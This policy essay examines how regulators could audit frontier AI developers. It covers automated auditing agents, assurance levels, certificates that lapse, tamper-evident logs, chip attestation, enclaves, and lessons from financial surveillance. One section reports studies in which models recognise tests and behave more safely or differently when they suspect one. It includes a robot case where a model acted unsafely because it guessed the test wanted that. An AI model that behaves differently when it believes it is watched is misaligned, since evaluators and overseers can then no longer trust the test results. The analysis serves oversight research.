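Researchers plant faults so that they have a known answer to grade an agent against. An agent that misses a planted fault would probably miss a similar natural one, but finding a planted fault is weaker evidence that it would find a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that short, targeted training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, so their planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that emerge gradually from ordinary training. Their agent also started with the information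 that every model contained a planted behaviour, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop looking.

The agent's success rate affects how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden fault, and the agent never reports a fault that isn't there. If it finds real faults 58% of the time, a clean audit lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds them 22% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. Nobody knows which rate applies to a real frontier model, because nobody knows which planted faults most resemble natural ones. Repeating the audit every night might not help, since the agent may miss the same fault for the same reason each time.

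### When the model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, but models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models a mix of test and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of commercial models, the newest scored highest.

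A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act differently as a result, but there is some evidence that models do act differently. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of its other runs. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise found that models refused more requests when they recognised a test. If suspicion caused the difference in the robot study, a test that the model always recognised would understate its rate of unsafe behaviour by more than a third.

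Models that suspect a test may act more safely only because suspicion is more common in scenarios where the safe choice is obvious. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that added or removed a model's reasoning about being tested to see whether this affected its behavior. The intervention changed how often models acted covertly in one experiment but had at most a small effect on their answers in another. Suspicion can also lead to unsafe behavior. In one robot run, the model suspected a simulation, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with the unsafe action.

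Test recognition is a particular problem when comparing versions of a model. If a new version recognises tests better than the certified one, its scores could improve even if its behaviour in ordinary use is the same or worse.

Researchers have tried to make the tests more realistic. Petri 2.0 added software that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. This and better seed instructions cut by a median of 47.3% the rate at which Claude models showed that they recognised a test. However, Anthropic counted only cases where the models said they recognised a test, and it later reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes recognised one without saying so. The more realistic scenarios also hid the opportunities for misbehaviour so well that some models never noticed them.

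A newer approach gives the auditor the instructions, tools and code that a company uses in real deployments. In tests for cheating on coding tasks, Anthropic found that audits using this approach won 32.8% of comparisons for realism, up from 4.6%. The models cheated about as often in the more realistic tests, so the less realistic ones may not have been misleading, at least in this case.

Auditors could also examine real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two experts on this approach. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors must sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect an audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, objects that random samples can't reveal new problems before they happen. A continuous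 monitor could use tests to look for rare dangers and logs of real use to check whether the test results match everyday behaviour.

### Matching the audit to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues propose three schedules for checking a developer, based on how quickly different things change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as a model's behaviour and the settings of its safeguards.

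Gomez and colleagues reach a similar view by asking how quickly an audit's conclusions go out of date. They expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to expire soonest, partly because people keep inventing new ways around its safeguards, so a model could need retesting even if nobody had changed it. Conclusions about logging and access controls last longer, and those about who has authority to stop a release last longest.

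Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What it can detect | What it can miss | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
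| 2: Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
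| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that the designers of the system had never considered | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

In the example of the internal model that went live on Tuesday, before its tests finished on Thursday, auditors would probably miss the breach in a Level 1 audit of the public product. In a Level 2 audit, they would find it if they happened to sample that deployment. At Level 3, they would see the deployment as it happened.

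Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The cost seems manageable for those companies. At one major model every 110 days, auditing each at Level 1 would cost roughly $1 million to $2 million a year, or at most 0.4% of the revenue at which the strictest state duties begin.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary, does not commit the companies to reach a particular level, and sets no date for finishing the audits. On its face, a company could meet it by signing a contract for a three-week review.

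### Certificates that lapse

An annual certificate can remain on a company's website long after the model it describes has changed. Brundage and colleagues instead propose live certification, in which each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safeguard settings. A material change to any of these conditions would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change.

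Suppose an auditor certifies the claim about break-ins on March 2. The certificate covers a particular set of weights, a filter set to a stated sensitivity that blocks requests for hacking help, and use of the model through the public service or an internal coding tool.

On March 9, the developer gives its staff the retrained copy. The monitor detects that the weights don't match the certificate and marks the internal tool as under review. That night it runs the automated audit, in which the new version helps with 19 of 1,000 break-ins, compared with 4 for the certified version. The certificate lapses for the internal tool but remains valid for the public service, which still uses the old weights.

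On March 23, the product team lowers the filter's sensitivity because it has been blocking legitimate security researchers. The model's weights haven't changed, so a monitor that checked only the weights would miss this. But the auditor tested the model with the stricter filter, so the certificate for the public service lapses too.

A lapse means that the auditor's evidence no longer covers the system people are using, which doesn't prove that the model has become dangerous. The new filter might be just as effective as the old one, and a day of testing could then restore the certificate.

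Certificates would also need an expiry date, since people can find new ways around a safeguard while every listed condition still holds. Information security and aviation already have versions of this system. An aviation company must apply to amend its approval if its activities change so that it no longer meets the requirements. But Brundage and colleagues place certificates that lapse automatically at Level 3, which isn't ready. A simpler version, with an expiry date and a list of approved model versions, could probably start sooner.

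### Which changes are material?

The example assumes that someone has decided which changes count. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this, including on how large a change in a model's abilities should require a new certificate. AI auditors have no equivalent of the established thresholds that financial auditors use to decide whether an error is large enough to matter.

If every change to a model invalidated its certificate, a developer that adjusted its model daily would never hold a valid one for long, and people would soon ignore the lapses. If the developer decided which changes invalidated the certificate, it could call each adjustment minor, as Kwon and Casper warn.

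A test score offers a more objective rule, but it matters which versions are compared. Suppose a model helps with 4 break-ins per 1,000 tests, and each of 20 daily updates adds one more. A monitor that compared each version with the previous day's would find a difference too small to distinguish from chance, even as the total rose to 24. Comparing each new version with the last certified one would catch the increase.

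Even then, a score covers only the behaviour that the tests measure. An update could leave the break-in results unchanged but give the model a dangerous ability in biology that no claim on the certificate covers. Different changes therefore seem to need different rules. Turning off or weakening a listed safeguard, or adding a new way to reach the model, could suspend the certificate immediately, because these changes are easy to detect and remove something the auditor relied on. Retraining could trigger the automated tests, with a person deciding any case near the threshold. A large training run or access to powerful new tools could require a full review whatever the scores, since the old tests may not cover what the model can now do.

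## Getting evidence out of the company intact and confidential

A certificate that lapses when a model's weights change is useful only if someone outside the company learns of the change. The developer holds nearly all the evidence. An outsider who receives some of it needs to know that nobody has altered it or left anything out, while the company needs to know that sharing it won't expose model weights, trade secrets or users' conversations.

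Keeping evidence intact conflicts with keeping it confidential. A company could best convince a regulator that a log is genuine by handing over the original with everything it refers to, but a leak at the regulator would then expose all of it. A summary is safer to share, but the regulator has to trust the company that it is accurate. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from other industries, such as showing some material only to a few auditors, on site, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest newer methods, such as AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share.

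### Hash-chained logs

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. The log for the model that went live before its tests finished might look like this, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

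| Entry | Previous entry's fingerprint | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: engineer switches off the release check | None | 7c1e |
| Tuesday: model goes live | 7c1e | a940 |
| Thursday: tests finish | a940 | 3fd2 |

Suppose a manager later changes "Tuesday" to "Friday", so that the model seems to have gone live after its tests. The second entry's fingerprint changes to, say, 51b8. The third entry still contains the old fingerprint, a940, so anyone who checks the chain will see that the two don't match.

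The manager could put 51b8 into the third entry, but that would change the third entry's fingerprint too, and so on down the log. A computer can recalculate the whole chain in seconds, so a chain that never leaves the company proves very little. The chain becomes useful if the company sends the latest fingerprint to a regulator every night. A regulator who received 3fd2 on Thursday could later detect the rewritten log without having read any entries in the meantime.

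An outsider could work out a short, predictable entry from its fingerprint. If the entry can only be "passed" or "failed", for example, they could calculate both fingerprints and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint prevents this.

The chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since its fingerprint was sent out, but not that the entry was true when it was made. If the deployment software recorded the wrong day, the chain would preserve the error.

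Hash-chaining a log is well established and takes little computing power. Git, the software that most programmers use to track changes to code, links its records in a similar way. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that combines a hash-chained log with signed records from an external witness. When the witness was off, the system refused all admissions for the rest of the run. A developer could build its deployment software the same way, so that no model goes live until an outside witness has signed the log entry.

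### Signed statements from chips

The company normally controls the software that writes the log, and could swap in a version that omits inconvenient entries. Hardware attestation is meant to reveal such a swap. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the machine starts up, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control, and the chip signs these fingerprints.

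Suppose a regulator wants to check that a developer is running the agreed version of the logging software. The regulator sends the chip a random number, such as 58213, and the chip returns a signed statement containing that number and the software's fingerprint. The number stops the company from reusing last month's statement. If the fingerprint matches the agreed version, that version is running on that chip.

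The regulator also has to know what the agreed version does, so the code must be open to inspection. Anyone who builds the program from that code should get a file with the same fingerprint. *KNOX* (2026), a design for testing generative models under a regulator's rules, also signs the policy it enforces so that nobody can swap in a more permissive one. A compliance monitor could sign its list of duties in the same way.

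A signed statement covers only one chip, not the others in the data center. Its reliability also depends on the manufacturer, because anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could forge statements. Trask and colleagues describe the guarantee as strong as long as the manufacturer and the operator of the machine don't collude. This condition is less reassuring when the manufacturer and operator are the same company, as when Google runs models on chips it designed.

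Attestation is commercially available, but not yet at the scale of a frontier training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged in April that attestation was better suited to checks on single AI chips than to runs that span hundreds or thousands. *Beyond Training* (2026), which looked at services that run finished models, found that Google Cloud sells attested machines but doesn't offer attestation through its Gemini service, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document no attestation for their services. It still concludes that companies could comply with a requirement for attested inference within two to three years by adapting existing equipment.

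### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. With attestation, two parties can use an enclave to compute something from secrets they don't want to show each other. In a standard example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer. Both check that the enclave is running a program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything, and then they enter their bank balances.

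In an AI audit, the company would supply the model weights, the auditor would supply the test questions, and only the score would leave the enclave. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes software called PySyft for managing such exchanges. In 2024 it ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes the procedure. Each side published a dummy version of its secret material. A researcher wrote the test code using the dummies, both sides reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave then ran it on the real material.

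The trial was tiny, with GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, standing in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset standing in for the institute's confidential tests. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and agreeing on what to run took most of the rest. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that both the model and the data were public, so the trial tested the procedure but not whether either side would trust it with something valuable.

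A second trial, which Google announced in August 2026, used real secrets. The nonprofit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with prompts of its own. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the testers couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

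The testers still had to trust Google in several ways. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts call only approved functions, which can't send data out. Rewriting Gemini's code to meet this condition was too much work, so some of it went in without inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. The 2026 paper by Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, lists these as problems to fix. It also says that larger models will need enclaves that span many machines, whereas this trial used a single H100.

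An enclave can show which test ran on which model, but not that the company's staff use the same model. A developer could submit a better-behaved version for testing. To check for this, the regulator would need to compare the fingerprint of the weights in the enclave with the one in the deployment log.

### One-way data links

An ordinary network connection between a developer and a regulator could give an intruder at either end a route to the other. A one-way link, or data diode, uses hardware that can carry data in only one direction. A common design has a light source at the sending end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the receiving end, so no data can travel back. Power plants and military networks have used such links for years.

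If the link carries data only outward from the developer, an intruder in the regulator's office can't use it to reach the developer's computers. But this doesn't limit how much data the developer could lose. At 100 gigabits per second, a common speed for a data-centre connection, one terabyte of model weights would leave in 80 seconds. If the link could carry only one 32-byte fingerprint per minute, sending the same weights would take about 59,000 years.

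*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would combine these two protections. It would sit on the connections between a data centre and the outside world, calculate fingerprints of all the traffic, and send only the fingerprints to an inspector over a dedicated fibre. A passive splitter on that fibre would give the company a copy of the signal, so the company could check that the device was sending nothing else. The device would send the fingerprints on a fixed schedule so that no one could hide a message in the pauses between them.

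The inspector could later choose a fingerprint and require the company to produce the data it was made from, in a facility where software would check the data without showing it to the inspector. The parts exist, but the complete device still needs testing. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### A monitor that releases only a finding

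An AI monitor could read a lot inside the company and send out very little, as in Scher's proposal for AI-assisted code review. In the running example, the monitor might read the deployment log, the test records and the code changes in an enclave on the company's premises, then send the regulator one line, such as "Duty 14: possible breach, log entry 2".

Suppose the monitor checks 50 duties a night and can answer only "no breach", "possible breach" or "cannot tell" for each. Its answers would carry about 80 bits a night, roughly as much as ten characters of text, so an attacker who took control of the monitor could leak very little through them. If the monitor could write a free-form paragraph, the attacker could put a trade secret in it.

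Attestation could show that the agreed monitor produced the finding, but not that the finding is right. The regulator would therefore still need to inspect some of the underlying records, including some from cases where the monitor reported no breach.

The company may also want to see what the monitor sends. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) tests a system in which a confidential AI service must declare a report in a log the user can read before sending it to the service's provider. In the test, the declared and delivered texts matched exactly. The same rule would let a developer check that the monitor wasn't leaking secrets. It would also show the developer what the regulator knew, but if the log's fingerprints had already gone out, no one could then rewrite the log undetected.

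The components exist separately, and using them together to monitor a frontier developer's compliance is still a proposal.

### Work that never reaches the log

All these tools protect only records that exist. If an engineer copies the untested model to a server that isn't connected to the deployment log, the hash chain stays intact, the chip's signatures stay valid, and the monitor finds no breach in the records it reads. Nobody has altered the log, but it is incomplete. Baker and colleagues treat checking a company's declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared uses as separate problems.

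Omissions need not be dishonest. A hash chain would not have revealed the contractor platforms that Anthropic overlooked, for example.

Consecutive numbering can reveal some missing records. If incident tickets skip from 186 to 188, the company has to explain what happened to 187. But if nobody opened a ticket for an incident, the numbering will have no gap. To find such an incident, the regulator needs to compare the log with a record that someone else keeps, or that the company keeps for another purpose. Compute accounting makes this kind of comparison with chip-hours. Scher suggests using product releases, since the company would find it hard to explain a public product that runs on a model missing from its internal records.

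Physical records can help too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that both sides monitor the entrances of data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at missile plants under the START treaty. Cameras inside would help show that nobody was adding, removing or modifying chips.

To find entries missing from the deployment log, the regulator has to start with the servers and look for each one in the log. Picking entries from the log and checking them against the servers only shows whether those entries are accurate. Financial auditors look for unrecorded debts in a similar way, starting from suppliers' invoices and later payments instead of the company's list of what it owes.

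#### Random checks

There may be too many records to compare them all, but a random sample can reveal widespread false reporting. If a fraction p of the records is false and an inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreported 0.1% of its records. This holds whether the company has a million records or a billion.

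Sampling is much worse at finding a single breach. If one entry in a log of 10,000 is false, a random sample of 3,200 has only a 32% chance of including it. A skipped safety test could easily leave just one false entry, so software should check every entry in a short list such as the deployment log. Sampling is better suited to huge collections such as network traffic or agent transcripts.

The company also mustn't be able to predict the sample. A coin-flip procedure that Cankaya and colleagues use elsewhere in their design would work here. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the two numbers together determine the result, so neither side can control the selection.

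Sampling from the log can't find work that nobody logged. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would narrow this gap by fingerprinting all traffic that crosses the data centre's boundary, including traffic from undeclared work. A company could still hide information in the small random variations in a model's answers. In the proposal's worst case, it could smuggle out about 40 megabits per second this way from a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. The device also wouldn't directly detect secret work whose results stayed inside the building.

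### The monitoring channel as a target

A regulator that collected logs, test results and open alerts from several developers would have a list of their weaknesses. Bank regulators already hold similar material, and a breach in the United States shows that it can be exposed.

On February 11, 2025, Microsoft warned the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, of unusual activity between an administrative account and OCC staff mailboxes. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) wrote that it had confirmed the intrusion on February 12 and disabled the account. In its first public notice, on February 26, the OCC (2025) reported "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". Six weeks later, it told Congress that the intruder had reached highly sensitive information about banks' finances.

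The intruder had probably been reading the OCC's emails for about 21 months. *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (SIFMA, 2025), a letter from four financial trade groups, dates the start to roughly May 2023 and puts the total at about 148,000 emails. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks regularly give the OCC assessments of their own security flaws. At the time, the OCC had not told the banks whether the stolen emails included any of these assessments.

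People familiar with the matter told Robertson and colleagues that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Citigroup, which was under a consent order from the OCC, kept doing so. A former OCC enforcement lawyer called the banks' response a sign of a "fundamental breakdown of the examination authority". The OCC said that its on-site examiners still had access to the information they needed.

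SIFMA and the other groups asked regulators to let firms keep sensitive data on their own systems, where examiners could read it but not easily copy it. The groups had an interest in sharing less, and their letter also asked for fewer overlapping examinations, but the regulators adopted much of the idea. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) offers on-site review, direct reading from a bank's own systems, and redacted or summarised documents for the most sensitive material. The agencies also promise to notify affected banks within 72 hours once they reasonably believe a breach has occurred and know which banks it affects.

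AI regulators could start with this arrangement instead of adopting it after a breach. The developer would keep the records and the regulator would keep their fingerprints, which would be nearly worthless to a thief. The fingerprints would also let an inspector reading records on the company's premises confirm that a record was the one the company had committed to months earlier. That would partly answer the usual objection that the company controls what the inspector sees.

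The monitor inside the company also needs protection, because an intruder who took it over could read everything it can. The monitor rarely needs the model weights themselves, since a fingerprint is enough to show whether they have changed. It could have read-only access to the logs and no general internet connection. Both sides could be required to approve each update to its software, and attestation could show that nobody had installed a different version.

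Even with these precautions, a developer might cut the connection after a breach, as the two banks did. A state AI office that relied entirely on a live feed would see nothing, whereas the OCC still had examiners in the banks. The rules could let a developer pause the feed for security reasons, but require it to keep logging and to admit an inspector within a day. A developer could use a security scare as an excuse to stop the feed, so the regulator should treat any unexplained gap as an alert.

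## Alerts, false alarms and the record of financial surveillance

After a monitor raises alerts, people have to sort the urgent ones from the trivial ones (triage), investigate those that look serious and decide whether to penalise anyone. A few emails might settle the case of the model that went live on Tuesday and finished its tests on Thursday. But a system that watched every log at several developers could raise thousands of alerts a day, and no regulator has run such a system, so it is unclear how its staff would cope.

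Financial regulators and banks have much more experience with automated monitoring. Regulators have used software to watch stock markets for decades, and banks have used it to look for money laundering.

### Watching the stock market

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders to buy and sell shares and options in the United States. Exchanges and brokers report when each order was placed, where brokers sent it, and whether it was changed, cancelled or carried out. Cancellations matter because of spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to make others think there is more demand than there is.

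Regulators used to assemble this picture from several systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, describes that process as cumbersome and prone to error in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The SEC told the exchanges to build a single audit trail in 2012, and they reported that it was complete in July 2024.

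The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does much of the daily monitoring. It is a private nonprofit that oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. FINRA processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). An older FINRA podcast put the number at roughly 60 billion.

#### From an alert to a case

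Markets Media reports that FINRA may start an insider trading case with a tip from an exchange or an alert from its own software. Its staff look for unusual movements in price or volume, compare the trades with when the company's news came out, and map the relationships between the people who profited. If the case looks strong, FINRA refers it to the SEC, which can investigate further, bring a civil case or pass it to criminal prosecutors. FINRA made about 421 such referrals in one year.

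Software can find a well-timed trade more easily than it can show why someone made it. FINRA's *Fraud Stoppers* (2022) describes a case against the finance chief of a drug company, whom the SEC accused of tipping off his girlfriend about good news from a clinical trial. FINRA had listed people with suspiciously well-timed trades and asked him whether he knew any of them. He did not identify his girlfriend, who was on the list and lived with him. The trading data showed that she had bought shares, but investigators needed other evidence to connect her to the company.

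Some offenders also keep each trade small. One investment bank had a compliance analyst whose job was to stop colleagues from trading on stolen information. The SEC accused him of trading on stolen information about at least 45 events himself, using accounts in his parents' names. He made only modest profits on each event, for a total of more than $471,000.

Enforcement can be quick when the breach is public. In 2020, FINRA sent the SEC nearly 100 referrals about companies making false claims about COVID-19, including one selling a mouthwash that supposedly protected people from the virus. As a result, the SEC suspended trading in more than 30 companies in under a year.

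In 2025, FINRA referred 1,729 cases of all kinds to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement, roughly one for every 130 billion market events. It also barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235. These totals can't be used to calculate the software's accuracy, because FINRA also received about 15,000 investor complaints and carried out thousands of examinations, and the referral figure doesn't separate cases that began with an alert from those that began with a person.

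#### What the trail costs

The SEC estimated in 2016 that running the trail would cost about $55.8 million a year. The initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. One reason is that the system was planned for about 14.6 trillion records a year but was receiving 154 trillion by 2024.

The SEC has since relaxed some requirements to save money. CAT LLC's revised *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) puts this year's expenses at $147.0 million, including $77.5 million for cloud hosting and $8.9 million for legal costs.

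Who should pay for the trail has been harder to settle. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding order as arbitrary, though Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the ruling left the trail itself intact. The court's main objection was that the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025), the first version of this year's budget, therefore assumed no income. On those figures, the reserves would have run out by the end of September.

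In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary replacement. *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes it as splitting the cost of each trade equally between the exchange and the brokers for the buyer and seller. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged it too, and SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported their challenge on behalf of the wider securities industry. The revised budget forecasts only $15.1 million of income this year and a fall in reserves from $155.4 million to $23.5 million.

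On November 20, the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail and paying for it with money from Congress. The plan would save more than $100 million a year, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). That amount is about the difference between the 2025 budget and the revised 2026 budget, so much of the saving may already have happened. The public can comment until January 25, 2027.

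The SEC has allowed exchanges to stop collecting customers' names, addresses and years of birth, so regulators use other systems when they need to identify someone. An AI system monitoring a developer could likewise use coded staff identifiers and reveal a name only if an investigation needed it.

The other is timekeeping. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, firms would keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, check them before and during each trading day, and keep the results for three years. An AI developer wouldn't need that precision to put events days apart in order. But if a model went live two minutes after its tests finished, and the deployment server's clock was five minutes slow, the logs would falsely show a breach, with the model going live before the tests had finished.

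### Suspicious activity reports

Banks use transaction monitoring software to compare customers' payments with patterns that suggest money laundering, such as large cash deposits that are wired abroad the next day. An analyst reviews each alert from the software and either closes it or passes it to an investigator. If the investigator finds reason to suspect a crime, an American bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The bank doesn't need proof, generally has 30 days to file, and must not tell the customer. Law enforcement agencies can then search the reports.

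American banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious. Someone with $36,000 could try to avoid this by making four deposits of $9,000 on different days. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money is legal. Banks look for it by adding up a customer's deposits across days and branches. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015. He had withdrawn $50,000 at a time until his bank asked questions, then switched to amounts below $10,000.

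A pattern just below a threshold can also be innocent. A shop may take in about $9,000 a day and deposit it every evening. In 2017, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of a sample of cases in which tax investigators had seized money for suspected structuring. FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks in October 2025 that transactions close to $10,000 don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report. A monitor of AI developers would face the same ambiguity with a training run that stopped at 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below California's threshold.

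#### How many reports, and how useful

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or about 12,600 a day, along with 20.8 million cash reports.

In 2017, 19 institutions surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so at most about 4% of alerts led to a report. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up with the bank on a median of 4% of reports. If that share held for all 640,000, law enforcement would have followed up on roughly one alert in 625.

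These are the banks' own figures, published as part of a campaign to reduce reporting. They probably understate how useful the reports are, because an investigator who finds one in FinCEN's database may never need to contact the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies and reported in 2020 that more than 72% had used bank reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. In 2025, the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service said that about 87% of the cases it had recently recommended for prosecution had a main suspect who appeared in a bank report. Some of those reports would have been routine cash reports, and a match doesn't show that the report started the case or changed its result.

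European figures are worse. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that investigators followed up on only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports, a share that had hardly changed since 2006.

The American and European figures are compatible, because a large database can help an investigator who already has a suspect even if most of the reports in it never prompt an investigation. An AI regulator would benefit less from such a database, because it would have only a handful of companies to search for. It would mainly need alerts with information it didn't already have.

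### The "crying wolf" problem

Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) offers an explanation for why banks file so many reports. In his model, a bank watches its customers' transactions and forms a rough idea of how suspicious each one is. The government can't check that judgment directly. It investigates some of the transactions the bank reports, and fines the bank if it later discovers money laundering that the bank failed to report.

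If there is no fine for failing to report money laundering, a bank has little reason to look for it or report it. A moderate fine makes the bank report its most suspicious transactions. But if the fine is very high, the bank also reports transactions that are probably innocent, because even a small chance of the fine costs more than filing a report. The government then can't tell which transactions the bank really suspected. A bank that reports everything also has less reason to examine transactions carefully, since it will report them whatever it finds.

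A simplified version of the calculation shows how strong the effect can be. A company that wants to minimise its costs will report a possible breach when:

Probability of a breach > cost of reporting ÷ (chance that an unreported breach comes to light × fine)

Suppose a report costs an AI developer $1,000 in staff time, the state discovers one in ten unreported breaches, and the fine is $1 million, the most New York can seek for a first violation. The developer should report anything with more than a 1% chance of being a breach. If the fine were $100 million, it should report anything with more than a 0.01% chance, and nearly all its reports could be false alarms.

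Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example with a $1 million fine, a $9,000 fee would raise the cost of a report to $10,000 and the threshold from 1% to 10%. But a fee also discourages useful reports, particularly from a company that already wants to keep quiet.

He found the American record consistent with his model. Fines and reports had both risen, while money laundering prosecutions had fallen. This evidence is only suggestive, because prosecutors also changed their priorities after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

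The penalties in current state AI laws are probably too small to have this effect on their own. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company covered by the strictest duties, and such a company may worry more about publicity. But an automated feed could cause the same problem without any fine. If a company loses nothing by sending the regulator an alert, and failing to send one looks like concealment, a cautious company will set its monitor to send everything.

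One answer is to have the company rank its alerts and explain its most serious ones, while the regulator takes a random sample of the rest. The company would then have to commit to a judgment about which alerts are most serious, and the regulator could check over time whether the company was ranking them honestly.

### TD Bank and what the software never saw

A monitor can also raise too few alerts because nobody has connected it to the right records. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion to American authorities. According to the Justice Department, the bank's automated monitoring had excluded domestic electronic transfers between accounts, most cheques and several other kinds of transaction. About 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth roughly $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

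Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank in about five years. One of them moved over $470 million, much of it in large cash deposits, and gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Staff had noticed some of this activity and joked about it in messages. The bank had known about weaknesses in its monitoring for years but limited what it spent on fixing them.

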